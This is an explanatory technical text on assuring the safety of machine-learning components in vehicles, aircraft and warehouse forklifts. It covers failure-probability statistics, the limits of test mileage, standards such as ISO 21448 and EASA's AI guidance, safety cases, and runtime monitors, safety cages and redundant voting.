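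This gives the three sensors failure probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that two or more miss the same pedestrian is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. To support the same figure by testing the whole car, BMW would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure, so the calculation reduces the number of encounters needed by a factor of 100.

This saving depends on the sensors failing independently. Werling and colleagues themselves note that radar and lidar both have trouble telling stationary objects from the background. Suppose this causes both sensors to fail in one encounter in 5,000. The car would then fail to brake nearly 20 times as often as calculated, and there would be about an 80% chance that a sample of 1,000 encounters contained no such case.

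Their remedy is a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability distribution for each one. The engineers draw a separate diagram for each hazardous scenario. Rain, for example, both shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and makes the road slippery. With arrows from rain to both effects, the simulation accounts for how often late detection and long braking distances occur together. Treating them as independent would underestimate the risk.

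The engineers run designed experiments on a test track to find out which influences matter. In an example with invented data, Werling and colleagues examine how four factors affect the distance at which a sensor detects a vehicle that partly blocks the lane. In 100 runs that vary one factor at a time, the angle of the blocking vehicle seems to have no effect, but 96 runs that cover all 16 combinations of the factors show that it shortens the detection distance only at high speed. The first series missed this because it varied the angle only at low speed.

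They also record the detection distance, whereas the sign detector's formula distinguishes only hits and misses. A late detection can still reduce the impact speed, so counting it as a complete failure would overstate the risk.

For the partly blocked lane, Werling and colleagues simulate 100,000 encounters and find that about 5.6 in 100,000 lead to a severe or fatal injury. At one encounter every 50 hours, that is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ injuries per hour. In their illustrative figures, human drivers cause 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ such injuries per hour in all situations together, so the car's rate in this scenario alone is about seven times the human rate. They also find that the car's own speed contributes most of the risk. The engineers in the example therefore leave the sensors as they are and limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane.

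The calculated risk covers only causes that somebody has identified. If nobody thinks of snow on the sign, the diagram omits it and the calculated risk is too low. BMW therefore has a team that analyses every stop the system makes because the driver did not take over or something went wrong, and it can switch the function off on particular stretches of road. Werling and colleagues write that the car performs within expectations but give no field data to support this.

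### The dispute over separate frameworks

Werling and colleagues reject the separation between ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 for cars without a supervising driver. They accept that insufficiencies and faults need different measures, but argue that much of the development work is the same, and that keeping two sets of documents consistent takes effort and can leave gaps in responsibility.

Werling and colleagues also find each standard inadequate by itself. Under ISO 26262, developers are expected to resolve every error they find, which they cannot do for software that interprets camera images. Under ISO 21448, developers are expected to break down the acceptable risk of the whole car into targets for its components, but the standard is vague about how. In their own hazard analysis, Werling and colleagues do not distinguish whether a missed obstacle results from a software bug, a broken chip or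 a misread image. In a car without a watching driver, they cannot rule out any of these causes for most hazards.

This argument is convincing for the analysis of the whole car, since the pedestrian is in the same danger whatever the cause. But at lower levels of the analysis, Werling and colleagues keep much of the division they criticise. Their simulation covers only insufficiencies. They calculate random hardware failures separately where ISO 26262 requires it, and control software bugs through that standard's development methods, without giving them a probability. Pai expects a similar combination in aviation, with rigorous development for the code and a probability for the network's errors. In practice, Werling and colleagues therefore disagree with ISO 21448 mainly about where to divide the work.

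Werling and colleagues would also like future car standards to link integrity levels to failure probabilities, as IEC 61508 does, and to let developers set the acceptable risk separately. The same calculation would then give both a component's failure probability and its integrity level.

### Aviation rules for machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to connect a model's performance to the safety of the aircraft. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that assurance of an AI system includes robustness tests, controls on the training data, and a clear link to the aviation safety assessment. EASA also insists that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations.

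EASA's more detailed concept paper also asks applicants to specify how performance metrics relate to the safety assessment, according to *AI Safety* (2025), a conference paper on helicopters and other rotorcraft. For binary classifiers, *AI Safety* makes this link by tying each metric to a way the classifier can fail. EASA's September paper gives no formula, so a manufacturer could propose a method like the binomial one but would have to defend it.

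EASA sorts AI systems into four levels according to the role of the people who use them.

| Level | Role of the AI | Likely example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Automatic sorting of recorded flight data |
| 1 | Assists people | The alert about a No Entry sign |
| 2 | Decides or acts under human oversight | Automatic braking that the crew can override |
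| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention | An aircraft that taxis without a pilot |

The levels do not measure how bad a failure would be. A level 1 alert could be critical if pilots rely on it in fog, so the manufacturer still needs the failure condition classes to set a probability limit. EASA also warns that putting a person in the loop is not enough by itself, because people may trust a system too much or too little. This warning applies to the sign detector, whose lenient target depends on pilots continuing to look for signs themselves.

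For AI tools that engineers use on the ground, EASA proposes basing approval requirements on how much people rely on the output. A tool may need no approval if someone independently checks all of its output. If people rely on unchecked output in safety-related work, they should qualify the tool as strictly as the risk demands.

None of this is binding yet. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a formal proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. It covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, and EASA says it responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had still not published its responses in September. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that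 EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, to adapt the specifications to individual fields of aviation.

Guidance for level 3 systems is at an earlier stage. In June 2026, EASA released a draft of the concept paper's third issue (EASA, 2026), which adds these systems and reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Comments were due by 12 August.

The industry is writing its own standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE International, a US-based engineering standards organisation, calls ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as the first international standard to set out best practice for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment. The two organisations formed a joint committee to write it in 2019, and EUROCAE invited public comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025).

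The target publication date has slipped repeatedly. An older version of EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* gave 31 December 2025, and the committee's slides in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE still listed the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

Its title has also become more modest. The draft for public comment was called a "process standard" for products implementing AI, while the current title refers to "considerations" for systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE plans a separate report on reinforcement learning and another on use cases, both for June 2027. According to Pai, the committee has already drawn on parts of the method for the sign detector, so the report on use cases may include a calculation of this kind.

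## What testing can show about rare failures

The system that warns taxiing pilots of No Entry signs is allowed to miss a sign on at most one taxi operation in 5,000. A developer who tests it on complete operations will see few failures, perhaps none. A run of successes is still evidence, but its strength depends on how many operations the developer tested and how the developer chose them.

### Tests without a failure

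Suppose that the system fails on each operation with the same probability *p*, independently of the other operations. The chance that it completes *n* operations without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The developer chooses *n* so that a system exactly at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

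About 3/*p* operations without a failure are enough to claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below *p*. This follows because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. For the sign system the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁴, so the test takes about 15,000 operations.

For a machine that runs continuously, testing is counted in hours instead of operations. Showing that it meets a limit of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3, takes about 30 million hours of testing. That is about 3,400 years for one machine, or almost three and a half years for 1,000 machines, running day and night.

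The 95% means that a system whose failure probability is at or above the limit has at most a 1 in 20 chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that the system is good enough. Many good systems also fail the test. If the sign system's true failure probability is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 15,000 operations without a miss. A developer can allow for one miss by deciding in advance to run about 23,700 operations.

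According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at SIL 4, but acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. Demonstrating even the most lenient SIL 4 limit, 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, would take 300 million hours of testing.

### Littlewood and Strigini on very high dependability

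Aircraft makers work to a still stricter limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered this reasonable because, even if aircraft met it, a fleet of 1,000 would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. They asked whether anyone could show that complex software meets this limit.

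Their argument uses Bayesian statistics, in which a tester starts with a belief about the system and updates it with evidence. In a simple version of their model, the initial belief is worth *b* hours of failure-free running. After *t*₀ real hours without a failure, the probability that the system runs for another *t* hours without one is

$$R(t) = \frac{b + t_0}{b + t_0 + t}$$

A tester with no initial belief has *b* = 0, so after 1,000 hours without a failure there is an even chance that the next 1,000 will also be failure-free. For even odds of surviving a billion hours, the tester would have to observe a billion failure-free hours. With only 1,000 hours of testing, even odds of surviving a million hours require *b* = 999,000, so nearly all the confidence comes from what the tester believed before testing.

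Littlewood and Strigini then examined where such a strong belief could come from. Finding and fixing bugs brings diminishing returns, because the bugs that cause the most failures show up first. In data from one command and control system, the testing time needed to reach a given average time between failures was 22 times that average after 40 failures and 70 times after 130. A good record with a development method also gives only limited support. If the method has succeeded in all *n* of its uses, and the engineer knows nothing else, the expected chance of another success is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or 92% after ten successes. Independently written versions of a program tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

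Combining these kinds of evidence supports stronger claims, but Littlewood and Strigini judged those claims still too weak. They concluded that no method existed for validating ultra-high dependability in systems that rely on complex software. In their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), they still held this view but rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit. How much a developer can claim depends on the system and the available evidence.

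### Kalra and Paddock on driving miles

Kalra and Paddock applied the same statistics to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by the research organisation RAND. In 2013, 1.09 people died in US traffic per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do not have a higher death rate, testers would have to run them for 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

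Real fleets will have fatal crashes, so realistic figures are higher. If driverless cars were 20% safer than people, the same fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it, which would take about 500 years. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish safety before release and that developers need other methods.

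*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates of this kind use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection is correct for large improvements. For a fleet 80% safer than human drivers, the approximate formula gives 78 million miles, fewer than even a fleet with no deaths would need. The objection matters little for an improvement of 20%, because that calculation involves dozens of deaths, and it does not affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from an exact formula.

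By an exact calculation, such a fleet needs about 435 million test miles if testers allow one death, and it has about a 75% chance of passing. The billions of miles in the headline figures are necessary only if the improvement is modest.

### Simulation, rare-event sampling and prior evidence

Simulation can produce many trials cheaply, including ones that would be dangerous on a road. It also provides the correct answer for every image, since the simulator placed each person in the scene. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, but pointed out that doubts then shift to the test equipment and the program that checks the answers. If simulated snow looks different from real snow, a million simulated operations may reveal little about how the component performs in winter.

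*Importance sampling* makes simulation more efficient by producing dangerous conditions more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose snow covers a sign on one operation in 1,000 and the system then misses it one time in ten, so that the true failure probability is 10⁻⁴. In ordinary simulation, the developer would need about a million operations to observe 100 misses. If the simulator puts snow on half of the signs, 2,000 operations are enough. Each miss then counts only 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, because real snow is that much rarer:

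$$\hat{p} = \frac{100 \times 0.002}{2000} = 10^{-4}$$

The saving is large, but the developer must have thought of snow and must know how often it actually covers signs. TR 5469 also recommends physical tests, to check the simulator against reality and discover hazards nobody has thought of.

Developers can also count evidence from before the test. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a system safety mailing list, argues in reply to Kalra and Paddock that nobody would build a driverless car without extensive precautions, so the realistic task is to work out how much test driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify.

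In a made-up case, component tests leave a developer 90% sure that the sign system misses one sign in 10,000, with a 10% chance that it misses one in 1,000. After 3,000 operations without a miss, the developer can be 99% sure of the lower rate, at a fifth of the cost of the full test. If the higher rate were instead three misses in 10,000, the same result would raise the developer's confidence only to 94%. The test easily rules out a system that is much worse than expected, but it provides little evidence against one that is slightly worse, so the developer still depends on the initial 90% in that case.

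### Fleet mileage in 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. This is almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a fleet without a death, but Waymo's record includes at least one. *Data*, an article on Waymo's crash rates in Phoenix, reports that a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell, and died after another car hit him. With one death, the 95% upper limit on the death rate is about 1.75 per 100 million miles, above the national rate of 1.09. The comparison is rough because Waymo's statistics cover city streets, while the national rate includes motorways. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo still lacks the mileage to analyse fatal crashes separately.

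For less extreme outcomes, the evidence is already strong. Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with any injury were 82% less frequent. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), Kusano and colleagues had found an 80% reduction after only 7.1 million miles, so the early estimate held up.

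These figures come from Waymo, but the insurers' institute IIHS found a similar result. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that IIHS counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) quotes IIHS's president, David Harkey, as saying that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large-scale expansion.

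Waymo's mileage does not make it practical to prove safety by test driving before release. At its stated pace of over four million miles a week, driving the 11 billion miles needed to show a 20% improvement would take about 50 years. Waymo also accumulated its miles on public roads after releasing the cars, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what a developer could prove beforehand. Waymo bases its release decisions on a safety case and uses the crash statistics to check them afterwards.

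### Why the sample matters as much as its size

The 3/*p* rule applies only if the trials resemble later use. If the sign system misses every sign in snow, a summer test of any length will not reveal the fault. Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody could convert a program's measured reliability in one environment into a prediction for another. Waymo's figures have the same limitation, because its five cities get no appreciable snow.

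The trials must also be independent, and the 12 images from one approach to a sign are not. If the network tends to succeed or fail on a whole approach, 15,000 images amount to only 1,250 trials, which support a limit of 0.24% instead of 0.02%. The images must be new to the network as well. Schweighofer and colleagues list data leakage, where information about the test data reaches the training process, among the common problems in their audits.

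Changing a model weakens the evidence from earlier testing. Littlewood and Strigini argue that after programmers fix a bug, the only way to become confident that the fix has not introduced a worse one seems to be another long run without failures. The problem is at least as serious for neural networks, because retraining can change a network's answers on any image. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 648 reported Waymo crashes between June 2025 and April 2026, spread over three software versions. Adding up the mileage of the three versions is sound only if each version is at least as safe as the last.

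A developer can replay old camera recordings through a new version of the sign system, because the system's alerts don't affect what the camera records. This works less well for a self-driving car, because its braking and steering affect what its camera records next. The developer must also not keep testing new versions until one passes. If 20 versions all have a failure rate exactly at the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing its own fresh test, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

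The assumption that nothing changes is usually wrong. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* acknowledges this but defends the calculation as a check on ambitious claims, because evidence that would not support a claim even under ideal conditions cannot support it under real ones.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four areas, by whether developers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour.

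| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a pedestrian crosses in daylight and the car brakes | Area 2: low sun blinds the camera, and the developers know it |
| Unknown | Area 4: an unusual road surface that would not confuse the car, though nobody has checked | Area 3: a pedestrian wears reflective strips, and nobody has tested them |

Developers deal with area 2 by improving the car or restricting its use, and confirm the result with targeted tests. They cannot write targeted tests for area 3, so they have to search for its scenarios with varied simulations and long drives on ordinary roads. Once they find a scenario, it moves to area 2, and once they remedy it successfully, it moves to area 1.

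The 3/*p* rule can put an upper bound on the risk from area 3, because a random sample of driving includes unknown scenarios too. If no hazardous behaviour occurs in 10,000 representative hours, its rate is probably below three per 10,000 hours. The risks from many very rare scenarios can still add up. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

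For the known scenarios, TR 5469 links the test data to the hazard analysis. In the text published by the Bureau of Indian Standards, developers have to answer four questions, which would read as follows for the warehouse forklift.

1. **Does every hazardous scenario in the analysis have matching data?** If the analysis lists kneeling workers, the data must contain some.
2. **Do the test data cover all reasonable variations of the situations that cause each risk?** Workers may kneel in a dark aisle, behind a pallet or with their backs to the camera.
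3. **Are there enough data for each situation, and are they diverse enough?** If the detector may miss at most 1% of workers kneeling in dark aisles, the developers need about 300 independent encounters without a miss for this situation alone.
4. **Are the results stable across inputs that a person would put in the same group?** The detector should not lose a worker who changes jackets.

The four questions start from the hazard analysis, so a developer could answer them all well and still know nothing about area 3, the hazardous scenarios that the analysts overlooked.

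### From evidence to a safety case

To draw a conclusion about safety from test results, data checks and design documents, developers use them as evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Developers start with a claim, such as "the forklift is acceptably safe in this warehouse", and divide it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes two common formats for safety cases. Goal Structuring Notation is a diagram of goals, strategies and evidence, and the other format uses claims, arguments and evidence.

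Researchers at the University of York developed *Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS), a method for the part of the safety case that concerns a learned component. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages, shown here for the forklift.

1. **Safety scoping.** The developers describe the warehouse, the forklift and the detector's role. They then list the safety requirements that the system's hazard analysis assigns to the detector, such as reporting a person early enough for the forklift to stop. These requirements do not depend on the choice of technology.
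2. **Safety requirements.** The developers translate them into terms that a machine learning engineer can test, for example a maximum share of missed people per image in every kind of lighting in the aisles. They have to consider the consequences of both missed people and false alarms.
3. **Data management.** The data must be relevant (images from the same type of camera), accurate (correct labels), balanced (enough kneeling workers) and complete (day and night). The developers write down why these requirements are sufficient, and build separate data sets for development, internal testing and verification.
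4. **Model learning.** They train the model, record their design decisions in a log and test it on the internal data.
5. **Model verification.** An independent team tests the chosen model against the requirements from the second stage, using data that the developers did not have.
6. **Model deployment.** The developers install the model on the forklift and test it in realistic scenarios. They also log its erroneous behaviour, so that engineers can design the rest of the forklift to cope with it.

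At each stage, the developers fill in a prepared argument pattern with their evidence. If verification fails, they return to an earlier stage, perhaps to collect more images.

AMLAS assumes that the requirements from its first stage are right, and leaves their justification to the safety case for the whole system. Imrie and colleagues adapt the method to reinforcement learning and demonstrate it on a simulated delivery vehicle. One of their requirements apparently allows the vehicle to hit an obstacle on one mission in ten. The vehicle could pass every later stage, with a valid argument that it meets this requirement, and still hit obstacles too often for use in a warehouse.

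Chen and colleagues add that AMLAS concentrates on development, does not fully deal with models that learn in operation, and demands much manual work.

### A stop-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

The most detailed public example of such an argument for a car also comes from York. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a report published by BSI, Hawkins (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a network that detects road signs in camera images. Hawkins presents the example as an illustration. It covers one round of development, leaves out some of the document's requirements, and assumes that other work deals with hardware failures and systematic faults.

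The car's safety analysis limits how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. From this limit and the car's braking distance, Hawkins derives three requirements. The network must detect a stop sign in 95% of images when one stands within 80 metres on the car's planned path, place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, and rarely report a sign that is not there. Read literally, the third requirement forbids only a false detection with a probability above 99% per image, but it presumably means that at least 99% of images without a sign should produce no false detection.

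Hawkins then combines the three requirements into one figure for the engineers, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. The network must reach this figure under all listed levels of rain, fog, glare, brightness, obstruction and damage to the sign.

The argument is weakest where it reduces the safety requirements to a single figure. A network that finds 90% of the signs and never reports a false one has an average precision of 0.90, which meets the engineers' requirement, but it misses twice as many signs as the safety requirement allows. Hawkins states that developers must justify the threshold against all three safety requirements, but does not do so. The report also does not give the permissible number of misses per 1,000 miles, so a reader cannot check whether 95% per image is enough.

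The table compares the data requirements with the evidence for them.

| Data requirement | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Images represent those from the car's camera | A different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution | Signs usually stand on the right of the road in Germany and on the left in the UK |
| Only signs found on UK roads | About 52,000 German images, with irrelevant signs removed | Signs that exist only in the UK are missing |
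| Boxes contain the whole sign, even if part is hidden | Trained annotators and random checks | No stated rate of labelling errors |
| Equal numbers of each UK sign | Wildlife warnings merged into one class, surplus speed signs left out | The network cannot tell the merged signs apart |
| Every viable combination of conditions | Artificial fog, rain and glare added to images | Artificial rain may differ from real rain |

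The listed conditions allow 1,728 combinations. If 52,000 images were spread evenly over these combinations and the 43 classes of sign in the data, there would be fewer than one image per combination and class. Some combinations are not viable, but there would still be far too few images to support a statistical claim about most of the others.

For verification, people outside the development team assemble a separate data set with extra images of extreme conditions, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. This is a good way to examine known hazards. But the set over-represents difficult images, so the score on it does not measure the failure rate on the road, and Hawkins gives no confidence level for the score.

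Hawkins regards fog as especially difficult for the network and requires the network to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver. The selected model keeps an average precision of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 on an artificial scale. That result shows where the model's performance drops below the requirement, but not how well a driver would see the sign in the same haze. Hawkins suggests that developers could respond by limiting the fog in which the car may operate.

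### Can a safety case persuade without proving?

Critics object that a neat argument can convince a regulator even if the evidence is weak. The people who write a safety case usually want to release the system, so they tend to look for evidence that supports the release. Chen and colleagues list this confirmation bias as an unsolved problem. They also report that engineers sometimes draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made, and that the notation offers little guidance on whether the evidence is sufficient.

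One response is Assurance 2.0, a framework by Bloomfield and Rushby that requires developers to record *defeaters*, or reasons why a claim might be false. For the stop-sign detector, a defeater would be that a network with an average precision of 0.90 can miss 10% of the signs. The developers must refute it or explicitly accept the remaining risk. The framework makes known doubts harder to ignore, but it doesn't address doubts that nobody raises.

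A well-structured argument is not evidence, as the objection says. But the usual alternative, a certificate that the developers followed the recommended practices, also requires an inference. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on what dependability they could claim for a system built with the practices for a given SIL. A safety case at least states the inference, so anyone who compares Hawkins's requirements can find the mismatch between 0.90 and 95%, which they could not have found from a certificate.

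Developers can also state how much doubt remains. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that nobody can normally be certain of a safety claim and that expert judgement will probably remain part of such cases. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that the sign system misses at most one sign in 5,000. In the worst case, the remaining 1% stands for a system that misses every sign. The probability of missing the next sign is then

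$$0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0.0002 \approx 0.0102$$

which is about 50 times the limit, although the assessor is almost sure that the system meets it.

A modest test of 1,000 representative operations without a miss removes most of this doubt. It rules out a system that misses every sign and brings the worst case to within about 2% of the limit. But if the 1% is doubt about whether the test images represent the airport, or whether the program checking the answers is correct, another 1,000 clean operations of the same kind barely reduce it.

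## Detecting and containing errors during operation

Tests can show that a detector rarely misses people but not that it never does, so designers also have to decide what the machine does when an error occurs. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469, a system that stays safe despite a failure is preferable to one that relies only on a better model. Such a system can use one or more of three methods that TR 5469 describes: a monitor that switches to a back-up, a supervisor that limits the output, and redundant models that vote.

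### A monitor that switches to a back-up

A *runtime monitor* is a separate function that checks an AI component in operation and intervenes if something looks unsafe. For example, it could protect the warehouse forklift when a learned planner is steering.

1. The planner sends its commands to a switch. A conventional back-up controller, which can only creep along a marked line and stop, feeds the same switch.
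2. The monitor checks the planner's inputs, commands or internal values several times a second.
3. If a check fails, the switch disconnects the planner and passes on the back-up's commands.
4. The back-up slows or stops the forklift, and the planner regains control only after a reset.

The simplest back-up cuts the power. Whatever the back-up does, the design fails if the monitor misses the error or reacts too late. For example, a forklift moving at two metres per second might need three metres to stop. If the monitor waits for five suspicious images in a row, at ten images per second, the forklift travels another metre, so the monitor has to start reacting at least four metres before an obstacle.

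The back-up also needs its own source of information. If it stops only for obstacles that the planner's camera detects, it misses the same obstacles as the planner. Because a back-up may act only twice a year, a fault in it can stay hidden for months unless engineers test it regularly.

### A supervisor that limits the output

A supervisor, also called a *safety cage*, is a conventional function that restricts what the learned planner can command while leaving it in control.

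1. A laser scanner measures the free distance *d* ahead of the forklift.
2. The supervisor calculates the highest speed from which the forklift can still stop within that distance.
3. If the planner requests a lower speed, the supervisor passes the request on unchanged. If the planner requests a higher one, the supervisor substitutes the limit.

For a speed *v*, a processing delay *t* and a braking deceleration *a*, the forklift can stop in time if

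$$v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le d$$

With a delay of half a second and braking at 1 m/s², the speed limit is 2.7 m/s when five metres are free and about 1.6 m/s when two metres are free. The supervisor does not have to detect whether the planner has made an error, because the same limit applies whether a misread image or a flipped bit caused the request for full speed.

Limiting the command is not enough by itself, because a forklift cannot change speed instantly. If it is already travelling at four metres per second with five metres free, a lower limit comes too late. Control engineers solve this with a *barrier function*, a quantity that must never fall below zero. Here it is the spare distance:

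$$h = d - v\,t - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The supervisor blocks every command that would make the spare distance *h* negative, so the forklift can always stop in time. At two metres per second with five metres free, *h* is two metres.

This guarantee depends on its assumptions. On a wet floor where the brakes achieve only 0.5 m/s², the spare distance in this example is zero. A worker who steps out from between two racks also immediately shortens the free distance. Engineers could assume that someone might step out of every gap, but then the forklift would have to drive very slowly throughout the warehouse. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can restrict a learned component so tightly that it merely imitates the limiter, and the operator gains nothing from the learning.

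### Several models and a vote

Redundant models do the same task, and a voter combines their answers.

1. Three networks each look for people in the scene.
2. The voter matches their outputs, for example by treating boxes that largely overlap as the same person.
3. The forklift stops if at least two networks report a person in its path.

If each network misses one worker in 100 and the misses are independent, the vote fails only when two or three networks miss the same worker:

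$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003$$

That is about one worker in 3,400. The forklift could instead stop whenever any network reports a person, which would reduce the misses to one in a million, but it would then also stop for a false alarm from any of the three networks. The voter itself can also fail, and it has no clear way to combine the results when the networks report the worker in three different places.

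As with the two cameras in dark aisles, the result is much worse if the networks share a cause of failure. Functional safety engineers call failures with a shared cause *common-cause failures*. Suppose one miss in ten has a cause that affects all three networks. They then all miss the same one worker in 1,000, and the independent misses raise the total to about one in 800. Even 100 such networks would still miss at least one worker in 1,000.

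Different networks can fail together because they share training data or a sensor. Networks trained on the same faulty labels tend to miss the same people. Mud on the only camera hides a worker from every network that uses its images, even if the developers built the networks differently.

TR 5469 lists ways to make redundant models differ, including separate teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware and sensors. Each removes only some causes.

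| Measure | What it helps against | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the calculation three times on one network | A brief hardware error | Every error of the network itself |
| Training three networks from different random starting values | Chance differences in training | Gaps and wrong labels in the shared data |
| Using different images and labelling rules | Gaps in one data set | Anything the shared camera cannot record |
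| Using different kinds of sensor | Glare or darkness that affects one kind | Objects that are difficult for all of them |

TR 5469 also suggests using simulation to demonstrate that redundant networks have no common-cause failures, but a simulation can do this only for the causes it includes. Measuring joint failures directly requires the large-scale testing that engineers had hoped to avoid by using redundancy. By the 3/*p* rule, showing that the combination misses fewer than one worker in 100,000 takes about 300,000 representative encounters without a joint miss.

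### What a monitor can check

Conventional input checks can count defective pixels, measure the light or detect that the camera has stopped sending images. *Out-of-distribution detection* estimates how far an image differs from the training data. Checking each pixel against a simple range rarely works for this, because every pixel can have an ordinary brightness while the image as a whole is new. A frozen camera delivers images that each look normal, so the checks also have to compare successive images. Input checks don't help when the detector misses a worker in an ordinary image.

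Output checks look for implausible results, such as a person detected four metres ahead who disappears a tenth of a second later. Poretschkin and colleagues, in the Fraunhofer catalogue, suggest comparing the output with earlier outputs or with separate distance and speed sensors. They also mention the hazard of a detector reporting so many objects that the rest of the software cannot process them in time. Comparing outputs over time cannot reveal a person whom the detector never found, because there are no detections of that person to compare.

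Monitors can also use values from inside the network, such as how strongly its artificial neurons respond or how confident it is in its answer. Developers can also train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning, although networks with the same gap in their training data will agree on the wrong answer. If the monitor is itself a trained model, developers have to justify how independent it is from the model it checks, according to TR 5469.

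### Why a network can be confidently wrong

A classifier usually calculates a score *z* for each class and converts the scores into confidences that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the forklift's classifier recognises people, pallets and floor markings, and a worker is crouching under a tarpaulin. The scores are 1 for person, 6 for pallet and 2 for floor marking. The formula then gives a confidence of 98% for "pallet". It cannot express "none of these", because it compares the scores only with each other.

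Training makes this worse. A common loss function is −ln *p*, where *p* is the network's confidence in the correct answer. The loss is 0.105 at 90% confidence and 0.010 at 99%, so training can keep lowering it by widening the gaps between scores even when every answer is already right. Unusual inputs can widen the gaps further. If an input far from the training data doubles all three scores in the example, the confidence in "pallet" rises to 99.96%, although the network has less basis for its answer.

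Developers can partly correct this by *calibration*, which adjusts the confidences so that, for example, 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right. But the adjustment is based on a particular set of images and may not hold for others. A threshold that works in daylight can therefore let confident errors through in fog, where the monitor is needed most.

### What a 90% monitor achieves

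A monitor that catches 90% of a detector's errors makes the machine ten times safer only if it catches the dangerous errors at the same rate. Suppose a forklift's detector misses 1,000 people in a year, of whom 100 are in the forklift's path and 900 are behind a fence or walking away. A monitor that catches only those 900 misses has caught 90% of the errors but none of the dangerous ones.

| Monitor | Harmless misses caught | Dangerous misses caught | Overall rate | Dangerous misses left |
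|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good at both | 810 of 900 | 90 of 100 | 90% | 10 |
| Better at harmless misses | 860 of 900 | 40 of 100 | 90% | 60 |
| Catches only harmless misses | 900 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 90% | 100 |
| Concentrates on the path | 300 of 900 | 99 of 100 | 40% | 1 |

The monitor in the second row is realistic. If it compares successive outputs, it will catch brief gaps in detecting people who walk around in plain view, but it will miss the kneeling worker whom the detector never found.

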